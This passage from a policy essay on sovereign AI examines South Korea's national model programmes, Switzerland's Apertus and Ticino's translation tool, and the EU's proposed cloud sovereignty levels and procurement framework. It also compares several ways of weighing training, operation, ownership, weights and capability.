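Dropping Motif makes little sense if the aim was to reach 95% of frontier performance, but it may have been reasonable if the aim was a model that Korean offices and factories would use. Outsiders can't judge whether it was, because the ministry didn't publish the teams' usability scores. When 서 later asked experts how to run the third round, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed measuring usability with reproducible figures, such as response times, running costs and results from public-service trials. Lee would also limit any foreign index to a pass mark or 20–30% of the total, so that the national budget isn't spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The 25 points that the ministry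 gave the index were already within that range.

### From 95% to "near China's best"

Ryu said in August that the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed. By October the ministry had decided it needed a second, frontier programme, because the companies and the government both thought AI competition had entered a new phase since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. The original programme continues. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the ministry will choose its two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier programme in March.

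The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. Private companies must also contribute money, and one opposition lawmaker put their share at 11 trillion won. Each team in the existing competition gets about 1,000 chips, which Ryu considers too few to keep up with frontier models.

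The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had first considered giving the programme to the two finalists. He changed the plan because handing so many chips to particular companies would look like favouritism, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). The finalists can apply to join, or concentrate on industry-specific versions of their models.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and staff to begin developing a top-level domestic model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose around February whom to invest in (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). In late October, the ministry still hadn't decided whether to set up a special company.

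The new programme has a more modest target than its name suggests. Ryu said that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and hoped instead for a model close to China's top open ones (quoted by 안, 2026, in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). According to a January 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If that still holds, a South Korean model that met the target would be at least seven months behind the best American models.

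Korean companies can already download open Chinese models of that standard for free. The money would therefore have to buy engineers who can train at this scale, a model whose training data Koreans chose, and protection in case Chinese companies stop publishing their models. These are good reasons, but they come from the training and weights criteria and have little to do with capability. The programme is also meant to make South Korea less dependent on American models, but it needs 10,000 more American chips, which will make the country more dependent on American export licences.

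Lee Seong-yeop, the Korea University professor who had supported the ministry on Naver, doubts that the ministry needs both programmes, because companies and public bodies would probably choose a successful Korean frontier model over the finalists' models. Bae replies that industry doesn't need a huge frontier model for everything, and that cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. His argument amounts to the named-task threshold, which is a better defence of the original competition than the 95% target.

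### Small models and a translator in Ticino

CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models in its index lag far behind the frontier, but adds that countries are finding jobs they are good enough for. By mid-2026, from-scratch models made up about 40% of the model projects in the index, the highest share so far. About two-thirds of them had fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, 40 times that number.

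South Korean companies have built larger models. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion weights, about a third more than A.X K1, and 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that its average over 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points. LG also made its model much larger, which its research co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, called unavoidable for a company that wants to compete with global giants. Despite its larger size, LG's model came last of the four on the Artificial Analysis index.

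Judgements of Apertus depend on the tests used and the models it is compared with. Hernández-Cano and colleagues stress multilingual tests, and say that on these it approaches the best fully open models and rivals or beats some models released only as weights. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that on knowledge and logical reasoning the larger Apertus model usually scored below Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 models of about the same size, and below OLMo 2, an American model with less than half as many weights. All these results are for the first release, from 2025.

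The Italian-speaking Swiss canton of Ticino nevertheless chose Apertus to translate official documents, many of them confidential. Its staff may use online translators such as DeepL, but they must follow data protection rules and, if necessary, first remove personal details by hand. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus for translation in stages, the last of which used human translations and feedback. The canton runs the fine-tuned model in its own data centre.

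CNAS presents the tool as better than Meta's Llama Scout at translating confidential documents. The evidence is a benchmark that Artificialy ran itself, with these results in EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B, after fine-tuning | 94% |

Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus was worse than Scout. EPFL gives no score for a fine-tuned Scout, so the test compares a fine-tuned model with a general-purpose one and can't show that Apertus is the better model to fine-tune. EPFL also doesn't explain what the percentages measure. The result is still useful to the canton, which needed a good translator and didn't need to know whether a fine-tuned Scout would be better.

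The canton didn't need a Swiss model for confidentiality either, because the hosting protected the documents. It could have run Scout on the same machines, and Artificialy's earlier tool used Mixtral, a French open-weight model. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, said that the benchmarks were promising, and that another important reason for switching was that Apertus publishes its training data and respects the rights of the people who wrote it. This open training satisfied the canton's ethical concerns, but several models could have met its capability requirement.

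### How far a frozen model falls behind

Ticino's tool should translate a given letter as well in 2029 as it does today, but it will fall further behind the best models. Epoch AI's index gives an idea of how fast. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Models that don't reason this way improved by 6 points a year.

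If a model starts d points behind the frontier and nobody improves it, its distance after t years is

d + 14t

A country that obtained the best model in the world and then froze it would be 14 points behind after one year and 42 after three. The three-year gap is slightly more than twice the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model that was already 10 points behind when frozen would be 24 behind after one year and 52 after three.

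At the same rate, the frontier would have moved by about 12 points in the nearly 11 months between the first version of Apertus and Apertus 1.5. The new version had to improve by that much just to avoid falling further behind.

These projections rest on a trend of about two years, and progress could speed up or slow down. Fine-tuning can also improve an old model considerably, as Thomson Reuters found with Qwen. But the calculation shows why parity and fixed-share targets are expensive. A government that adopts one has to pay for new training runs as long as frontier models keep improving. If it only wants a translator or a fallback, it can stop once the model does the job and spend the money on maintaining its machines.

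### Does anyone use national models?

The argument for a capability condition starts from the claim that people won't choose a weaker domestic model. That claim needs support from usage figures, which are scarce. Governments publish benchmark scores and parameter counts much more readily. EPFL mentions about 100 cantonal employees in the first trial of Ticino's translator, but all of them translate daily and had asked for such a tool. The South Korean ministry credited SK Telecom with large-scale commercial use, but Lee's report of the August results gives no number of users. Download counts wouldn't show how much a model is used either, since someone can download it and never run it again.

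Better evidence may come after 15 December 2026, when South Korea is due to launch "AI for all", a set of free services that teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao built on domestic models. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that they will include general chatbots and agents that connect to government systems. Bae has promised that they will be as good as the services of global companies. That is a bold promise, since two months earlier Ryu had called matching the leading American companies unrealistic. But a chatbot that can deal with Korean government offices might be more useful to Koreans than a more capable one that can't.

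Koreans can already use ChatGPT, so how many try the free domestic services will be less informative than how many still use them months later, and for what. If they use the domestic service for government forms and ChatGPT for everything else, the domestic model will have proved competitive at a specific task but not in general use.

Governments can also create demand by buying domestic models. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should become the first customer of domestic AI companies instead of building public chatbots itself, so that startups have a sales record to show other buyers. This could help a good but little-known model, but it could also sustain a bad one that officials have to use. If ministries had no choice of model, the government couldn't judge its quality from their usage figures.

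## Combining the criteria, and where the requirements stop

Suppose Switzerland had a model that met all five criteria. Swiss engineers trained it from scratch, a public university owned it, kept a copy of the weights and ran it in Lausanne, and hospitals preferred it to ChatGPT. It would still run on chips from Nvidia, a California company. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and ASML needs mirrors from the German company Zeiss and light sources from a factory in San Diego.

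The regress argument against sovereign models is that if a country must control everything its model depends on, and everything those things depend on in turn, the requirements never end and no model qualifies as sovereign.

### No country makes everything

García-Herrero and Dutta point out that a test based on producing AI at home would leave only the United States and perhaps China as sovereign. Even those two would fall short if the test covered the whole supply chain. The American companies that design the best AI chips rely on TSMC to make them, and even TSMC's factories in Arizona use ASML's machines. China's chipmakers also rely heavily on equipment they bought from ASML.

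Some dependences are more serious than others. If OpenAI switched off a Swiss hospital's chatbot, the doctors would notice within minutes, but if ASML stopped selling machines to TSMC, they might not notice for years. A definition of sovereignty that no model can meet treats these dependences as equal, so it can't help a government choose between running Apertus and renting ChatGPT, even though renting ChatGPT leaves the government far more exposed.

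The list of requirements has to end somewhere, and there should be a reason for where it ends. Sellers tend to end it just before their own product, as Nvidia does by leaving out chips.

### Three places to stop

A country could require control only over things that foreigners can withhold quickly. But speed matters only in relation to how long a replacement takes. Suppose a service can run for a time T after a supplier stops delivering something, and finding a replacement takes a time R. If R is longer than T, the country has to do without the service for R − T. Some invented figures show how this works:

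| What foreigners withhold | How long the service lasts (T) | Time to replace it (R) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rented chatbot | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| A cheap part of the cooling system | 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |
| New chips, if another supplier will sell them | 4 years | 1 year | None |
| New chips, if the country has to make its own | 4 years | 15 years | 11 years |

Governments have reason to worry about losing access to cheap parts as well as to the most advanced technology. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. Within weeks Honda had to stop production at a car factory in Mexico.

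The two rows about chips differ only in whether somebody else will sell them, which suggests another stopping point. A country could leave out of its requirements anything that has several suppliers, though it would need to count those suppliers carefully. Nvidia, AMD and Google all design AI chips, but all three are American and use TSMC, so an order from Washington or a blockade of Taiwan could cut off supply from all of them. Huawei's chips come from a different country, but the US government has warned that using them may break US export rules.

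A third option is to require only what a country needs to run a model, not what it would need to train one. This makes the list of requirements much shorter. Training Apertus took thousands of GPUs, but the finished weights fit on a single Nvidia B200 chip. A few hospitals could share a modest number of machines and keep spares. But a country that meets only these requirements may never get a successor to its model.

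Where the requirements should stop therefore depends on what the model is for. Ticino could reasonably require only the ability to run its translator. South Korea wants to keep training models close to the frontier, so its requirements have to include training chips, and it has no quick replacement for Nvidia's.

### Where the computers are, who runs them and who made the chips

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute divide the hardware question into three levels of "compute sovereignty". A country can have AI computers on its territory, domestic companies that provide the computing, and domestic chipmakers. The Swiss supercomputing centre that trained Apertus gives Switzerland the first two, while Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany gives Germany only the first.

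Each level protects against something different. Computers on a country's territory are within reach of its police and courts. A domestic provider is harder for foreign courts to reach. Of the three, only domestic chips protect against an export ban.

These levels separate cases that the term "compute sovereignty" groups together, but they stop at the chip maker. If that means the company that designs and sells the chips, an American data centre full of Nvidia chips passes at every level, even though it would run short of new chips if China blockaded Taiwan.

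The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues for managing interdependence instead of trying to escape it. One reason is cost, since no small country could afford to build its own equivalent of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Another is that dependence can be mutual. Europe needs American chips, but the companies that make them need machines from the Dutch firm ASML, so a complete break would hurt both sides.

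That protection is limited. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, so even a country that owns something others need can face pressure from allies over how to use it. Most countries also have nothing comparable to withhold. Chile, for example, would struggle to threaten retaliation if it lost access to a model.

### The EU's four levels

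Managing dependence requires some way of telling tolerable dependence from the dangerous kind, and the European Union is trying to write one into law. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order that cut off Fable, the Commission published its proposal. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels":

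| Level | Main requirements | May a foreign company control the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its machines and customers' data there | Yes, unless its home country makes it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them |
| 2 | Staff are in the EU too, and the provider has a plan for replacing foreign software | Yes, if it can show that foreigners can't read the data or disrupt the service |
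| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved the foreign country |
| 4 | Foreigners don't control how the software develops, and the service has a stricter security certificate | No |

Providers would assess themselves for level 1 and pay an independent auditor for the other levels. To reach any level, a service must also meet every condition of the levels below it.

Governments would have to identify the public activities that matter to public order, in fields such as defence, justice, energy and health, and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. Everything else would use level 1. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one was adequate, if a similar tender in the past year had failed, or if complying would cost too much.

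The European Commission's requirements stop at software. The annex that defines the levels excludes hardware from the criteria, so even a cloud at level 4, the highest, could run entirely on Nvidia's chips. If hardware were included, probably no cloud would qualify for that level.

Level 3 has a less obvious gap in its ban on foreign-controlled subcontractors. At levels 1 and 2, a subcontractor is any company that contributes to the service under a direct contract. At levels 3 and 4, the definition adds that the company may need access to classified or sensitive information, so a foreign software company that never sees such information might escape the ban. Delos Cloud, the German operator of OpenAI's service for civil servants, could perhaps reach level 3 this way even though it runs on Microsoft's technology. It would fail level 4 as long as Microsoft decided how that technology developed.

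### Does the act cover models?

The levels hardly apply to the models. According to the proposal's introductory notes, remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but "the AI system itself and its underlying model are excluded". Courts use such notes to interpret a law but aren't bound by them as they are by its articles, though this note is clear. An Estonian ministry could run Alibaba's Qwen or a model trained in Tallinn on the same level 4 cloud, and its service would have the same level either way.

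The levels therefore grade operation and ownership, and leave out training, the weights and capability. The only rule related to training applies from level 2 upwards and forbids foreign companies from training their AI on data the service generates. It protects European data from foreign models but does not cover where the customer's own model came from.

They also grade sovereignty for the EU, not for the country using the service. Swisscom runs a Swiss model on Swiss machines, which is about as sovereign as a service can be in Switzerland. But Switzerland is outside the EU, so the service would fail level 1 unless Swisscom offered it through a company established in the EU. With the Commission's approval, a Swiss-controlled provider could reach level 3, but not level 4.

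Two other parts of the act do apply to models, though neither creates a legal category of sovereign model. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would have to give some credit for European technology, including models developed in the EU. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, and the credit must not be decisive. The act would also support "frontier AI priority projects" involving at least three member states. The EU would at least match the computing time those states contribute, if it has enough. The act defines frontier AI as models that approach, reach or exceed the state of the art, so capability matters a great deal here.

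The act was still a proposal in late 2026. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) described MEPs' aims for it, and a week later the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act* page), so the levels could still change. Even after the law took effect, governments would have a year to assess their risks, and public bodies would have up to another year to move to a different cloud.

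### Too weak, or too strict?

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, published by the think tank Open Future, argue that the act is too weak. They estimate that about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1, without the assessment of foreign access and disruption that the others get. They fear that the levels would become the maximum that public bodies can demand instead of the minimum. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign" clouds involving the big American companies. They also think software and hardware dependencies are too closely connected for the law to assess one and ignore the other. They would add critical hardware to the criteria, make it normal to use several cloud providers, and tell public bodies to choose open-source software first.

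Warso and Irion also worry about the exception at level 3, because the Commission could approve a foreign country after the act had passed. To qualify, the country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. After the order about Fable, it is hard to see how the United States could meet these conditions. But the Commission would make the decision, possibly during a trade dispute, so Warso and Irion want it to consult the public and publish its reasoning.

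The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, objects by contrast that the act would restrict too much. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that other critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Lawyers at Covington, on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, expect uncertainty until governments have finished their risk assessments, which could slow public bodies' move to the cloud. Different countries might also assign different levels to the same kind of work.

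The Commission defends the act in the proposal. Three foreign companies have over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission argues that "sovereign" versions of American services don't solve the problem because foreign law still applies to them. It responds to the charge of discrimination by saying that most public services won't need the highest levels, that companies from approved countries can reach level 3, and that world trade rules on public procurement allow exceptions for public order.

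The 70% estimate strengthens the Commission's case against ICLE but weakens it against Open Future. If most public work needs only level 1, American companies keep most of their public customers, so the act is much less protectionist than its critics suggest, but it would also leave most of Europe's dependence in place. That may be sensible for a library catalogue, but it would be harder to defend for a service whose importance nobody noticed until it stopped.

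### A score and a minimum

The Commission had already tried a different system when buying cloud services for the EU's own institutions. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives with different weights:

| Objective | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
| Strategic | 15% | Who owns, finances and directs the provider |
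| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans can run and maintain the service |
| Technology | 15% | Openness, and European independence in processors and software |
| Legal | 10% | How far foreign law reaches the service |
| Data and AI | 10% | Control of the data and of the AI models |
| Security | 10% | Whether Europeans monitor, repair and audit the service |
| Environment | 5% | Energy, materials and emissions |

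For each objective, the Commission divides a bidder's points by the maximum available and multiplies the result by the objective's weight. It then adds up the weighted scores. A service that got no points for supply chain and full marks for everything else would score 80%. Law has a low weight because the tender already contained other legal safeguards.

Unlike the proposed act, this framework covers AI models. Its data and AI objective is worth 10% of the total and has four factors, one of which is how far Europeans develop, train, host and govern the models. If the four counted equally, this factor would be worth 2.5% of the total, half as much as the environmental objective. None of the eight objectives measures how well the service works, which the Commission leaves to other parts of the tender.

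The framework also gives each objective a level from 0 to 4. At level 0, foreign parties have exclusive control. At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, the law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain. At level 3, foreign control is marginal, and at level 4, there are no critical foreign dependencies.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets a service's overall level at the lowest it reaches under any objective, and uses the score only to rank bids that meet the buyer's minimum. Using a foreign AI model would lower a bidder's score very little. But the guidance describes level 3 for data and AI as requiring AI designed in the EU, so a buyer that demanded level 3 under every objective could reject that bidder.

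For its first tender, the Commission set the minimum at level 2. According to the guidance, if a level 2 provider loses access to the underlying foreign technology, the service continues but without updates or security patches. A level 3 provider must guarantee that operations continue. This distinction is close to the withdrawal test, and it shows how much a buyer can accept while still calling a service "sovereign".

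In April 2026 the European Commission awarded a €180 million contract to four providers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). IAPP's *EU debuts new digital sovereignty assessment tools* names them as Post Telecom, STACKIT, Scaleway and Proximus. The Schwarz Group wants to run models from Canada's Cohere on STACKIT, so a cloud can pass a European sovereignty test and still offer a foreign model.

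Afterwards the Commission admitted that level 4 was "not today relevant", because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. A top grade that nobody can reach doesn't help buyers choose, so the Commission suggested relaxing level 4, at least temporarily, to separate providers that differ in other ways, such as how exposed they are to a hostile takeover. The regress argument thus applies to procurement too, and the Commission's response was to end the list of requirements earlier.

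### Four models under three rules

The same problem of combination arises for the five criteria. Here are four imaginary models with invented scores out of 10, purely for illustration:

| Model | Training | Operation | Ownership | Weights | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **University:** trained and run by a public university, but weak | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Adapted:** a foreign open-weight model, fine-tuned and run by a domestic company | 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
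| **Offshore:** trained by a domestic company, which runs it on an American cloud | 10 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| **Rented:** a closed American model with a local operator | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A government could require every condition, say at least 5 out of 10 on each criterion. It could take the average, with equal or unequal weights. Or it could judge each model by its lowest score. The results are:

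| Model | At least 5 on everything? | Average, equal weights | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | No | 8.2 (1st) | 2 (3rd) |
| Adapted | No | 7.2 (2nd) | 4 (1st) |
| Offshore | No | 7.0 (3rd) | 3 (2nd) |
| Rented | No | 3.0 (4th) | 0 (4th) |

Requiring every condition rejects all four models, so it doesn't distinguish between them. With a pass mark of 4, only the adapted model would qualify. The rule suits a minister who needs a yes or no answer, but that answer depends on the chosen pass mark. South Korea applied this kind of rule to Naver, where no benchmark score could make up for a borrowed encoder.

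The university model has the highest average score because its excellent scores for control make up for its poor performance. Averaging assumes that a point of ownership is worth as much as a point of capability, and that any loss of capability can be offset by more control, but few hospitals would accept a model that gave wrong answers because their country controlled it.

Changing the weights can also change the winner, even if every score stays the same. Suppose capability has weight w and the other four criteria share the rest equally. The university model wins if w is below one third, the adapted model wins if it is between one third and two thirds, and the rented model wins if it is above two thirds. A government that publishes only the final ranking could therefore have picked the weights to get the winner it wanted.

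Judging by the lowest score doesn't allow any such trade. The university model falls to third place, and improving its ownership or training would not raise its rank. This rule makes sense if an opponent will attack the weakest point, or if one failure stops the whole service. But it ignores the other four scores, so a model that scores 4 on all five criteria would tie with the adapted model, which is much better on four of them. It also requires treating a 4 for training as equally bad as a 4 for operation, which is hard to justify because the two measure different things.

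Whether a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another depends on which two criteria they are. A copy of the weights largely makes up for not having trained the model, at least until the copy is out of date. It doesn't make up for having no machines to run it on, and neither weights nor machines are much use if the model can't do the job. The lowest of the scores for operation, weights and capability is therefore a reasonable guide to what a country could use the day after a cut-off. On that measure, the adapted model gets 7, the offshore one 3, the university one 2 and the rented one 1.

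Training and ownership matter more in the long run. The university's engineers may build a better successor, while the team behind the adapted model may have to wait for a foreign company to publish a new base model. Adding these prospects to the day-after score would hide the choice between being safe now and being able to build later.

### Partial sovereignty

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, uses "partial sovereignty" for national efforts that control some parts of AI and rely on foreigners for others. Using this term is more honest than calling them "sovereign", because buyers learn that something is missing. They don't learn what, though, and a country that lacks chips is in a very different position from one that lacks the weights.

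Belli's account has three pillars: agency, interoperability and openness. Interoperability means that parts from different suppliers work together, so a ministry can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Openness lets people inspect and adapt what they use. These two affect different sides of the gap between T and R. Interoperability shortens the time needed to find a replacement, while openness lets a service last longer without its supplier. Neither supplies chips, so they help much more against an uncooperative software company than against an export ban.

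Singh and Sengupta, whose formula treats control over models as a matter of degree, use four pillars: data, computing, models and norms (the rules and standards for AI). They advise governments to divide spending so that the last rupee spent on each pillar adds the same amount of sovereignty, and to open up to the rest of the world until the benefit of a little more openness equals the added risk. They judge India to be weaker in models than in the other three pillars, which would justify spending more on models if the next rupee added more sovereignty there than elsewhere.

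This is a sensible way to divide a budget, and it explains why a country might stop well short of full self-sufficiency. But like the average, it lets progress on one pillar offset weakness on another. A government could follow the advice exactly, with good data, well-drafted rules and a respectable model, and still rely for all its computing on one foreign company that could switch it off. It would need to check each pillar separately, as well as the total, to notice that.
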